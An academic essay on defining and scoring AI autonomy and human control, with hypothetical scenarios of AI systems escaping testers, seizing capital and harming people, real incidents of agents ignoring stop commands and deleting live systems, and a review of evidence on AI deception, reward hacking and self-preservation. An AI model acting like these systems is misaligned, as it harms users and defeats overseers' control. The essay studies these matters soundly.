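The information measures leave goals out, and so does the operational definition, whereas the intentional definition is about little else. Anyone who wants to score an agent's independence must therefore decide whether goals belong in the score. The case for leaving them out runs as follows:

1. Two systems with the same goal can differ in how far people direct them.
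2. Two systems with different goals can be equally free of human direction.
3. What an overseer needs to know depends on how far people direct a system.
4. One can therefore define and score autonomy without referring to goals.

### What the premises establish

The coding agent establishes the first premise, since switching off approvals changes how much people direct it without changing its goal. Feng and colleagues' imaginary research agent would work equally well, because the premise requires only that such a difference be possible.

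For the second premise, suppose a firm leaves two agents running overnight, one translating a manual and the other looking for bugs in a program, and nobody checks on either until morning. Their goals are different, but they get equally little human direction. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow for such cases by grading the complexity of an agent's goals on a scale separate from its autonomy. That scale runs from pursuing one goal fairly directly to generating new goals without limit.

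Together these premises show that an agent's goal doesn't by itself determine how autonomous it is, but they don't show that goals have no effect on autonomy. Two cars with the same fuel can travel at different speeds, and two cars with different fuels can travel at the same speed, but changing a car's fuel may still make it faster. The premises support a goal-silent definition. Anyone who claims that a score is also goal-invariant has to check whether it stays the same when the goal changes.

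Overseers already use autonomy scores that don't depend on what the agent's goal is. According to Lassiter and Bent, researchers grade autonomy by how well the agent performs tasks, its role towards the user, and the user's role towards it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Feng and colleagues say that an agent's level can also help evaluators decide what to examine. At levels 4 and 5, evaluators might concentrate on the parts that handle long-term planning, and at levels 2 and 3 on the parts that decide when to ask the user for feedback.

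But an overseer also needs to know what could go wrong, which depends on the goal. So the third premise is true only if it means that the degree of human direction is one thing an overseer needs to know. This reading is enough to support the conclusion, which is about autonomy rather than overall risk.

### Four systems that followed instructions

A writer on AI risk has tested the concept of autonomy on four imaginary systems, all set in 2028. In the first, a financial firm adapts a language model to trade in the market and lets it operate freely within its allotted funds. The model can see much of the firm's data, and some of the most profitable strategies it finds are illegal, such as trading ahead of the firm's own customers. Somebody may check each day's trades for obvious offences, but the model's reasoning is opaque and nobody notices the illegal strategies.

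In the second, a terrorist group wants to blackmail a government into releasing a prisoner. It tells a system to develop a plan in secret and present it before carrying it out. The system settles on kidnapping an official but isn't sure this will work, so it arranges a trial run. It forges emails, hires a cab company and has a randomly chosen person locked in a room, telling the contractors it is a surprise birthday party. When the system reports back, the group decides the plan is too risky, shuts the system down and erases the logs. Nobody in the group knows that the victim is still locked in the room without food or water.

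Testers at an AI lab ask the third system, a partly trained model, to build an autonomous version of itself. It hides what it is doing and prepares to escape, and the testers report that it failed. Days later it reaches an outside network and works out what an autonomous AI would do. Because most countries have outlawed such systems, it concludes that it must be malevolent, and starts gathering resources and planning for its own survival.

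In the last scenario, developers tell a system to be self-aware and choose its own goals. It soon earns its own money but at first still checks in with people. Three months later it rarely asks its developers anything, and it eventually controls almost all the world's capital through intermediaries.

The writer concludes that autonomy is a matter of degree and that all four systems were, in some sense, following instructions. Even the one that chose its own goals was doing what its developers had asked. If following instructions rules out autonomy, then probably nothing is autonomous, and the concept is mostly a distraction in arguments about whether a disaster was really misuse.

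This is a good objection to the intentional account, but it supports the separation argument. All four systems were following instructions, which describes where their goals came from but doesn't distinguish between them. Human involvement while the systems worked did differ. The traders may have looked at the results every day, and the terrorists reserved a decision for themselves. The testers did nothing after the escape because they didn't know about it. The developers in the last scenario were involved at the start but barely involved three months later, so a measure of autonomy based on human involvement would give their system a higher score each month.

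The scenarios do count against using such a score to predict harm. The kidnapping system was the only one ordered to present its plan before acting, and an innocent person still ended up locked in a room. The score also depends on whether the grader looks at an agent's instructions or its conduct. A grader who read the kidnapping system's instructions would class the terrorists as approvers, which is level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. But the system treated the abduction as part of its planning, so a grader who followed its actions would find that nobody had approved the abduction.

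### Independence in doing something

Many definitions combine autonomy with goals. *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, which reviews 21 works, has a category called "autonomous goal-pursuit" for the ability to complete a complex task independently to achieve a particular goal. One reason for combining them is that independence is always independence in doing something.

Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, makes this point by comparing "autonomous" with "optimal". To call a route optimal, for example, means little until someone says whether it should be short, cheap or safe. Antsaklis holds that a system is autonomous only with respect to a set of goals G under a set of uncertainties U, meaning that it can achieve those goals despite those uncertainties without outside intervention. Its level of autonomy L is the product of a measure of each set:

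$$L = m(G)\times m(U)$$

An automated train in an airport terminal runs on fixed rails with little in its way, so the main thing that varies is how passengers get on and off. A car crossing a city has to cope with pedestrians, weather and other drivers. If both reach their destinations unaided, the car is more autonomous. But only uncertainties that affect the goals count. The design of an aircraft's cabin is irrelevant to its autopilot unless it changes the plane's weight. Changing the goal can therefore change both factors in the formula.

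Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention an old philosophical distinction between negative freedom, which is freedom from external constraints, and positive freedom, which is the capacity to pursue goals without assistance. Antsaklis measures something like positive freedom, which requires a list of goals. Operational autonomy is closer to negative freedom. An evaluator still has to name the task, but can then count how often people stepped in, and can use the same method for any other task. Similarly, carmakers have to say whether a fuel consumption figure is for city streets or motorways, but they measure both in litres per hundred kilometres.

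Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, treats autonomy and goal-directedness as separate dimensions of agency but thinks that autonomy depends on goal-directedness. He admits that a robot that chose its movements at random could act without outside intervention, but he argues that its independence would have no systematic purpose and that real independence requires goals of one's own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise hold that an entity without a goal is not an agent.

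Even if Dung is right, it follows only that an autonomous system must have some goal, not that its score depends on which goal it has. He also sets a low bar for having a goal, which bacteria and chess programs meet. Besides, a factory manager would have good reason to want to know that nobody is steering a robot that moves at random. Some classifications could count such a robot as autonomous. *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin, 2024) cites one by Tosic and Agha in which "weak" autonomous agency requires control of one's own state, reactivity and persistence, and only the "strong" kind also requires goals and initiative.

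In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) argued that a system's autonomy depends a great deal on which goals it has. They asked why people see a dog as autonomous but not a chess computer, which also has a goal. Part of their answer was that the computer has only one top-level goal, so it never has to choose between goals. In their view, an autonomous system needs several independent goals to choose from, but it need not have invented them. Someone who chooses between watching television and going to the cinema decides autonomously even if both options already existed. But Covrigaru and Lindsay were explaining what makes a machine seem to have a mind of its own, which is a version of the intentional idea, and a chess computer with only one top-level goal can still run unsupervised for years.

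### Norms of the system's own

A more demanding argument for including goals comes from the study of living systems. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three conditions for being an agent. *Individuality* means that a system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without an observer having to define the boundary. *Interactional asymmetry* means that it actively shapes its interaction with its environment, at least some of the time. *Normativity* means that it regulates this activity by norms or goals that it generates itself.

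They illustrate the conditions with cases that fall short in different ways. A gas in a container isn't an individual, because only the container holds it together. When a mother cat moves her kitten closer to warm it, this serves the kitten's norm of staying warm, but the mother is the one acting. The body of a person with Parkinson's disease produces its own tremors, but the tremors don't follow any norm. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions, since it maintains its own membrane, drives its own movement and stays alive by doing so.

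Barandiaran and colleagues also doubt that statistical measures such as Seth's can identify the source of an action. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it differ physically for only a split second. After that, gravity dominates both descents, so an investigator would need records of many nearly identical jumps to tell the action from the accident.

Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions don't require an agent to be alive. They still exclude most machines. Barandiaran and colleagues say that researchers should not treat a system that only optimises an externally fixed function as a model of agency. Popa, by contrast, accepts designers' goals as enough for minimal agency. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the conditions to language models such as ChatGPT and concludes that such a model is not the product of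 its own activity, does not generate its own goals and is not fully the source of its interactions. A coding agent would probably fail the conditions too, because the code it writes does nothing to keep the agent running.

But this argument concerns agency, and a supervisor can count interventions in the work of something that isn't an agent, such as the payroll program. Cummins (2014), in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, makes a similar distinction within the same school of thought. He thinks an observer can recognise autonomy in a tornado or a flame without caring what is good for it, whereas calling something an agent means treating some of its relations with its surroundings as having value. Cummins means autonomy in the constitutive sense, in which processes sustain one another, so he is not defending a count of human interventions. But his distinction shows that even some theories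 of autonomy modelled on living things don't require goals.

Barandiaran and colleagues would resist separating autonomy from goals, since they think that norms arise from the same organisation that makes a system autonomous. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still distinguishes agents from other physical systems partly by their having goals instead of equilibria.

### Frames of reference

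In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that measuring a system's agency requires first making choices that the system itself does not determine. Their four conditions for agency, based largely on those of Barandiaran and colleagues, are that a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. A *reference frame* is a set of choices about what counts as meeting each condition.

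A thermostat's boundary, for example, might or might not include the heater. Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer puts into a causal model. Its goal is even harder to determine, because every behaviour fits some goal. One could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. In reinforcement learning, a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour. Whether a system is adaptive also depends on the observer's choice of definition. A fixed rule for turning inputs into outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

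Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet defined frames mathematically or proved their claim. Cummins had used the same kind of reasoning against the kitten example. If the system is the whole family of cats, the source of the movement lies inside it, and the family may qualify as an agent.

Leaving goals out gives the evaluator fewer choices to make, which is some reason to do it. But an operational score still depends on a frame, because the evaluator must decide where the agent ends and which human acts count as intervention.

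The score can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A train's speed is also relative, and engineers measure it against the track because that is usually what they care about. Likewise, an overseer can choose a boundary that leaves the overseer outside the system. Abel and colleagues don't settle how to choose a frame, but they suggest usefulness for prediction or explanation as one possible principle. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) recommends thinking of agency as having several dimensions instead of seeking one canonical definition. On that approach, two evaluators with different frames may be measuring different things.

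### Goals that invite or resist intervention

Autonomy is harder to separate from goals when a system's goal affects how much people intervene, as with the agent that has to ask before deleting files. Some goals also give an agent a reason to avoid supervision. Feng and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent, whose objective conflicts with its user's, might exploit a user who has stopped paying attention by gradually persuading them to approve risky actions. Such an agent would become more autonomous because of its goal.

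Defenders of separation can reply that a cause is not part of a definition. Flu raises body temperature, but doctors define and measure temperature without mentioning flu. This is a good answer to the claim that goals must appear in the definition of autonomy. But if the evaluator scores autonomy by counting interventions, the score can still depend on the agent's goals.

A score based on settings, such as a list of the actions that need approval, stays the same whatever the agent is trying to do, partly because it leaves out what happens once the agent starts work. If a user approves every request without reading it, the settings still put the agent at level 4, even though in practice it is close to level 5. To measure autonomy in practice, an evaluator has to count what happens while the agent works, and should report which tasks it was doing.

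### Exchanging the goal

Suppose each system in the test cases had a different goal but was otherwise the same. The table shows whether the verdict on each system would change under each family of definitions. Operational autonomy is judged here by the system's settings.

| System and new goal | Operational autonomy | Intentional autonomy | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat: 5 degrees instead of 20 | No | No | Yes |
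| Payroll program: holiday pay instead of wages | No | No | Possibly |
| Coding agent with approvals: deleting old files instead of writing documentation | No | No | Possibly |
| The same agent without approvals | No | No | Possibly |
| System told to choose its own goals: told to run a bookshop instead | No | Yes | Possibly |

Counting interventions would give nearly the same results for operational autonomy. The supervised coding agent needs approval for every action whichever job it is doing, and its unsupervised twin needs none, though a programmer who noticed it deleting files might stop it.

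Intentional autonomy is defined in terms of goals, but replacing one assigned goal with another usually doesn't change whether a system has it, because the system gains no new power to choose. Only the instruction to run a bookshop changes the classification, because it takes the choice away. Even this is debatable, since the system may still be able to choose goals without doing so. Covrigaru and Lindsay would add that the number of goals matters, so giving the chess computer a second, independent goal could bring it closer to autonomy.

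Self-determination is the most sensitive of the three to a change of goal, although its formulas do not mention goals. With a target of 20 degrees, the thermostat switches the heating on and off, and its present state can help predict its next one. With a target of 5 degrees in an ordinary house, the heating never comes on. The thermostat's state is then certain, so both A and A∗ are zero. The coding agent's score might rise if its new job let it follow a plan in its own notes instead of answering messages as they arrived. Albantakis's agents also scored differently on different tasks, although they had evolved separately for each.

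Goals are easiest to exchange without changing the agent in agents built on language models, whose assigned goal may be a single sentence in a prompt. The payroll program's goal is built into its rules, so a version that calculates holiday pay is a different program, and its self-determination depends on whether it carries totals over from one night to the next. The exchange may be impossible for the bacterium that swims towards food, because its norms come from what it needs to stay alive, and giving it different norms would mean making a different organism.

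## What it means for humans to be in control

Counting interventions measures how often people step in, but not whether stepping in gets them what they want. A programmer can approve five hundred commands in a day without knowing what the agent has done to the project, and a householder who hasn't touched the thermostat since October may have exactly the temperature she likes. Judging which of them is in control requires a definition based on more than the number of human acts. Philosophers writing about weapons developed one such definition, which concerns who can answer for what a machine does. Another draws on cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation, and concerns whether people can achieve what they set out to do.

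### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input after launch. Campaigners demanded that people, not computers, stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and remain morally responsible for them. Many governments liked the principle, but nobody had worked out what it required engineers or commanders to do.

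In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the missing theory. They argued that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because that person may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on, or may badly misjudge what the machine can do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt an idea from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man who sees someone in trouble in the street may know he ought to help but be unable to go outside, so his behaviour isn't responding to his reasons. A brainwashed person's behaviour may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people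 act, and from this they derive two conditions for human control.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must also be disposed to respond correctly if circumstances change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It was tracking the wrong thing and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

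The *tracing* condition is that at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that other people may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The airline's refund agent could fail either condition. The airline pays a claim because the flight was late or cancelled. But suppose nearly everyone with a valid claim in the training records had attached a boarding pass, and the agent learned to pay anyone who attaches one. It pays the right people on most nights, but it would also pay a passenger whose flight had landed on time. It therefore isn't tracking the airline's reason, and a month of correct payments wouldn't reveal this.

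Now suppose an engineer knows about the boarding passes but assumes the refunds office is responsible for any bad payments. The head of that office accepts that she will answer for mistakes, but believes the agent looks up every flight. Neither person both understands the agent and accepts responsibility for it, so the agent fails the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

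The airline could fix both problems without adding any human approvals, by making the agent check arrival times and by explaining to the head of refunds how the agent works. This is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that high autonomy can and should go together with human control. Some critics of autonomous weapons had insisted that a human operator decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, since a person can be in control from a distance and well in advance. But in 2018 they doubted that existing targeting procedures would give commanders enough understanding, and they thought that the robots of the time could not track the relevant reasons on a real battlefield.

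Changing the surroundings can help too. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it drives in a lane that cyclists can't enter.

The two conditions require the reasons to be human but do not specify whose they must be. They could be those of an operator, a designer or a legislator. The reasons also do not have to be good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a weapon is under meaningful human control when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack. By the same logic, an airline would be in control of an agent it had told to reject valid claims in the hope that customers would give up.

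*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) presents a stricter view, on which the system must respond to reasons that justify an action, not merely to whatever motivates its principal. The dishonest airline would then lack meaningful control, which seems wrong if the point is to establish responsibility, because it would give the airline an excuse. The paper's more persuasive point is that a system can follow people's immediate reasons perfectly but fail to follow their more distant ones. A refund agent told to clear tonight's queue could do so by refusing every complicated claim, which would defeat the purpose of the refund policy.

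### From conditions to design properties

Neither condition comes with a test. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) points out that classical control theory deals with causal links between a controller and a machine, whereas meaningful human control depends on whether the machine's behaviour fits people's moral reasons and intentions. Engineers are much better at measuring causal links than at measuring this fit.

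In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worked on the tracking condition for cars that can switch between human and automatic driving, such as a Tesla with Autopilot. They compared this condition with an established account of control from engineering and traffic psychology, as a step towards specific design requirements.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed properties that developers could build into AI systems more generally. One is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. For example, a clerk who can see the refund agent's payments but can't stop them should not take the blame for them. The airline should either give the clerk a way to stop payments or make someone else responsible. An auditor could check this from job descriptions and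 access rights, which is far easier than finding out what a neural network is tracking.

Other researchers have used the conditions to diagnose deployed systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Suryana and colleagues applied tracking and tracing to interviews with 103 Tesla users. They looked for gaps between what drivers expected and what the cars did, and for drivers who didn't consistently follow proper procedures. The method locates failures of control but doesn't produce a score, and researchers have to adapt it to each kind of system. So it could help a company repair its refund agent, but it couldn't be used to rank two agents by how well people control them.

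### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people who warn about losing control of AI seldom define control. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody is in control of the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does, or of winning an honest lottery, because the winner is chosen by chance. What counts as "plausible" and "reliable" depends on the context.

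Chin and colleagues call whoever sets the goals an *entity*, and whatever the entity uses to achieve them a *system*. The entity may be a person, a company or a country, and the system may be anything from a thermostat to a fleet of lorries and their drivers. The two can overlap, as when a teacher is part of the system that achieves their own goals for a class.

When the definition of control is applied to humans, the goals in it are the humans' and not the machine's, so an evaluator can't judge whether people are in control of an agent's work without knowing what those people want. Chin and colleagues accept that an AI system with sufficiently goal-directed behaviour could also count as an entity under the definition, but people can lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, if fake evidence made with AI overwhelms the courts, judges may be unable to decide cases properly,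 even though no AI system is trying to run the courts.

Chin and colleagues set four requirements for being in control.

**Setting and resetting goals.** People have to be able to choose attainable goals and replace them when circumstances change. For example, a tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can save the holiday by booking a later flight, but may lose it by insisting on the original one. A person in a coma or a government that can't convene has lost this ability completely. It is only impaired in a jobseeker who keeps applying for unsuitable jobs and becomes steadily less able to pursue anything else. AI can make goals hard to change, because a company that has spent heavily on a system built for one purpose may be reluctant to replace it when that purpose no longer makes sense.

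Control requires a working control loop, in which the system senses its surroundings, decides what to do and intervenes, over and over again. A lorry driver with the sun in his eyes can't see the road. If he is drunk, he may see an obstacle but not decide to avoid it. If his brakes fail, he can decide correctly and still crash. Some failures are harder to notice. A bus company that plans its routes using data from its timetable app will overlook many elderly passengers, and the right medicine may do little good if it arrives too late.

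**Requisite variety.** The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby held that a system needs enough possible responses to deal with the disturbances it meets. Those responses also have to be strong and quick enough. A heater may be too weak for a blizzard, and a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is useless however powerful the heater is. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, since an owner may have capped a powerful heater to save fuel. The number of disturbances matters too. An office that easily answers one complaint may be unable to answer a thousand at once, and a programmer may likewise be unable to review an agent's commands when too many arrive together.

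**Sufficient alignment of sub-goals.** The goals of a system's parts have to serve the overall goal wherever they affect it. A driver's wish to learn the guitar doesn't affect a delivery company's goal, but a wish to steal the parcels does. If he drives off with the load, he has taken control from the company. Sub-goals can also conflict, as when one manager dismisses staff to cut costs while another hires staff to raise output. They may also rest on a poor measure of success. If the company pays a bonus for every barcode scanned at the right address, a driver can earn the bonus by scanning the parcels there and still keep them.

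The same accident can fall under several of these headings. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up after a rubber seal failed on a cold morning. One could call this insufficient variety, because the seal couldn't cope with the temperature, or misalignment, because the goal of launching often conflicted with the goal of launching safely. Chin and colleagues regard such descriptions as complementary. Having both helps when looking for a repair, since the first suggests a better seal and the second a less ambitious schedule. But because the headings overlap, a tally of failures by type would depend heavily on who classified them.

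The requirements can also conflict. A company's strict rules may bring its drivers' goals closer to its own, but they leave the drivers fewer ways to deal with a closed road.

This kind of control can exist without meaningful human control, and vice versa. If the refund agent reliably pays the right people but nobody understands how it works, the airline can achieve its goal, but the agent fails the tracing condition. If the agent meets both conditions but the banking network is down for a week, the airline has meaningful human control over the agent but still can't pay its customers. A court deciding who is responsible for a mistake will care more about tracing, while a passenger waiting for a refund will care more about whether the airline can pay it.

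### A failure of intervention

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety and alignment at Meta, was using an AI agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting messages without asking.

A Meta AI director tried to stop an OpenClaw agent that was deleting her emails. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who reproduced her account, described screenshots in which she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capital letters. It carried on, and one of its commands included a comment to keep looping until everything old was gone. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted in PC Gamer's *I had to run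 to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb* (2026). She ran to the computer, and the agent stopped only when she killed all the processes on it, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026). *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

Yue's explanation involves no hostile goal. Her inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", in which an agent's software condenses earlier text to make room for more, and her instruction to wait was lost. This explains why the agent began deleting without permission, but not fully why it ignored her later messages. However, an agent that doesn't check for new messages until it finishes its current job would behave the same way.

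In Chin and colleagues' terms, Yue's sensing and deciding worked, because she saw what was happening and correctly decided to stop it, but her interventions failed until she reached the computer. The agent's sub-goal of clearing out old messages also no longer served her goal of a tidy inbox with nothing important missing. By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's standard, the agent stopped tracking her reasons when it lost her instruction. Tracing is harder to judge, because few users could be better placed to understand such an agent, yet even she hadn't foreseen that a full inbox could make it lose a safety instruction.

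A stop message works only if the agent reads it and complies, whereas killing the process doesn't depend on the agent. A user who wants to be able to stop an agent from a phone therefore needs a way to kill the process from the phone.

### Four combinations of autonomy and control

An agent can have high or low autonomy under either high or low human control, so autonomy is not simply the absence of control. In the table, autonomy means operational autonomy, and control means that people can reliably get what they want from the agent's work.

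| | People are in control | People are not in control |
|---|---|---|
| High autonomy | A coding agent works all night on a separate copy of a project, which the programmer can test or throw away in the morning | An email agent keeps deleting messages while its user tells it to stop |
| Low autonomy | A coding agent shows every command to a programmer, who reads it and refuses the bad ones | The same agent shows every command to a programmer, who approves them all unread |

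A programmer who goes home while an agent works on a copy of her code has no say in its individual commands. She is still in control of the project, because the worst the agent can do is spoil the copy. If it could also publish the code, she would have much less control, even though her involvement would be the same.

Yue had told her agent to wait for her, so it was meant to have low autonomy, but it belongs in the top row because of what it did.

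An agent can have low autonomy even when no one controls it. If a programmer approves an agent's actions without reading them, the agent is close to unsupervised in practice, but it still depends on a person because it would stop if the programmer went to lunch. The same combination can occur without approvals. When an ordinary car is sliding on ice, the driver may be turning the wheel the whole time and have practically no control, even though the car has practically no autonomy.

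Autonomy and control can still affect each other. Each approval gives a person a chance to prevent a mistake, so lowering an agent's autonomy may increase control, but only if the person has the time and knowledge to judge each request. Requiring too many approvals can therefore reduce control, because it leaves less time to review each one.

### Whether more control is always better

*A new control problem?* (Nyholm, 2022) describes control as having at least five aspects: whether a thing fits one's values or instructions, how well one understands it, whether one can monitor it, how precisely and easily one can intervene, and whether one can change or stop it. Different people may hold different aspects. Control can also be more or less robust, as when a driver copes well in sunshine but not in snow. Nyholm argues, for a practical reason and a moral one, against the view that people should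 have as much of each aspect as possible.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives the practical reason. If a self-driving car obeys every spoken order immediately, a passenger who says "stop" on a motorway may cause a serious crash. The passenger has very direct control over the car's speed, but would be safer with less. Chin and colleagues would say that control at a lower level has undermined control at a higher one, since the passenger presumably wants to arrive alive. They cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which people gain control of some things by giving up control of others. For example, a shepherd with a dog can move the whole flock without directing each sheep.

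Nyholm's moral reason is that the value of control depends on who is controlling what. Self-control is often good in itself, whereas controlling another adult is usually wrong. If an AI system is an extension of its user's own agency, controlling it is a kind of self-control and may be admirable. But a robot that looks and acts like a human may represent a person, even if it has no mind. Complete control over such a robot would then symbolise something wrong, while having no control over it could be dangerous. Nyholm therefore advises against building humanoid robots without a strong reason, such as therapy for autistic children.

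In a 2023 reply, as summarised by Chin and colleagues, Vacek argued that people should want limited yet considerable control over AI. Controlling every detail of an AI system's behaviour would remove most of the benefit of using it. Vacek also denied that controlling another person is always wrong. Employers, teachers and heads of research teams have considerable control over other people, within the limits of their roles. A manager may check an employee's work but should not interfere with the employee's religion. Control over a humanoid robot might be acceptable within similar limits.

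This answers much of Nyholm's moral worry, but the comparison with employment doesn't cover the ability to stop a machine completely. People may need to switch off a dangerous robot, which goes further than dismissing an employee.

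## How human control is lost by degrees

People can lose control of a system so gradually that nobody can say when it happened, even while they keep every formal power over it. Suppose that in five years the airline with the refund agent still has an off switch, but nobody on its staff remembers how to handle a claim without the agent. Switching the agent off would leave thousands of passengers unpaid, so the manager in charge of the switch would hardly dare to use it.

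Loss of control is a partial or complete reduction in people's ability to direct a system, stop it, or get what they want. Researchers describe these losses by how much damage they do, what causes them, or how they unfold over time.

### Damage, cause and pace

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted a scheme that governments could act on. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They rated these 12 by severity and persistence. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to stop both the AI system from doing more damage and whatever it has already set off, not how hard it is to repair the damage already done.

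They distinguish three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm but is easy to contain. One coding agent wiped a company's database despite instructions to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

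The boundary between deviation and bounded loss is about 1.4 billion dollars of damage. Stix and colleagues took it from a 2011 American government assessment of threats to the country and adjusted it for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded losses and four were strict losses. Since none was a deviation, they concluded that "loss of control" shouldn't cover the incidents that happen today. Their choice of works weakens that conclusion, because works about the implications of future AI are unlikely to describe smaller incidents such as a lost database.

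The two axes are also less independent than they seem. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic cost for both, so all 12 scenarios lie on a diagonal line. The graph therefore can't show an expensive accident that is over in an hour, or a low-cost change that nobody can undo, and gradual loss may consist largely of such changes. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that people can lose control gradually without noticing, but they exclude human disempowerment from their study as too uncertain for their method.

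*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises how the 2025 International AI Safety Report sorts loss of control by cause. In *active* loss, an AI system behaves in ways that get round or oppose human oversight. In *passive* loss, people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust the systems or because their competitors are doing the same, and the decisions then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee effectively.

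Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* risk by how a catastrophe unfolds. Jedlička (2026) explains in *Why do we need social singularity?* that a decisive catastrophe is abrupt, like a sudden takeover by AI. An accumulative one builds up from smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption, which weaken society until it collapses. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds that no single agent or defining event causes this kind of loss, although a critical event may trigger the final catastrophe.

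The three schemes can give quite different accounts of the same case. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix and decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system. This caused a 13-hour outage. The table compares this incident with a scenario from Stix and colleagues' review, in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and they slowly recover it. The third case is an imaginary benefits office that has let AI decide its claims for ten years. Its payments are mostly correct, but no one there could take the work back.

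| Case | Degree of loss | Active or passive | Decisive or accumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent deletes a live system | Deviation, if the damage was below 1.4 billion dollars | Unclear, since the agent used access it already had | Neither, though many such accidents could add up |
| AI locks administrators out | Bounded | Active | Abrupt, but not decisive, because people recover |
| Benefits office cannot take its work back | Perhaps none, as there is little damage to count | Passive | Accumulative, if it leaves the state less able to survive a crisis |

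The schemes differ most on the benefits office because it has lost a great deal of control without doing much harm. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, report that some writers consider losing control a harm in itself, while others consider it a dangerous condition that may lead to harm. On the first view, a scale of economic damage is inadequate.

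Official definitions differ too. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this covers the agent that wiped the database. The International AI Safety Report's definition doesn't, because it requires "no clear path to regaining control".

### The evidence on active loss

Uuk and colleagues' assessment, published in October 2026, concerns only unintended active loss of control, particularly to AI systems that seek power. They identified eight properties that could help such a system escape control, then examined 19 studies that tested AI systems for them. Three of the authors separately judged whether each study really measured the property, whether it covered all of it, and whether the results would hold outside the test. They combined these judgements into a verdict on each property.

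| Property | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible, with the broadest evidence |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward used for training) | Weakly plausible |
| Agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion and self-preservation | Weakly plausible, from few or narrow studies |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | Speculative, since the two studies disagreed |
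| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | Weakly implausible |

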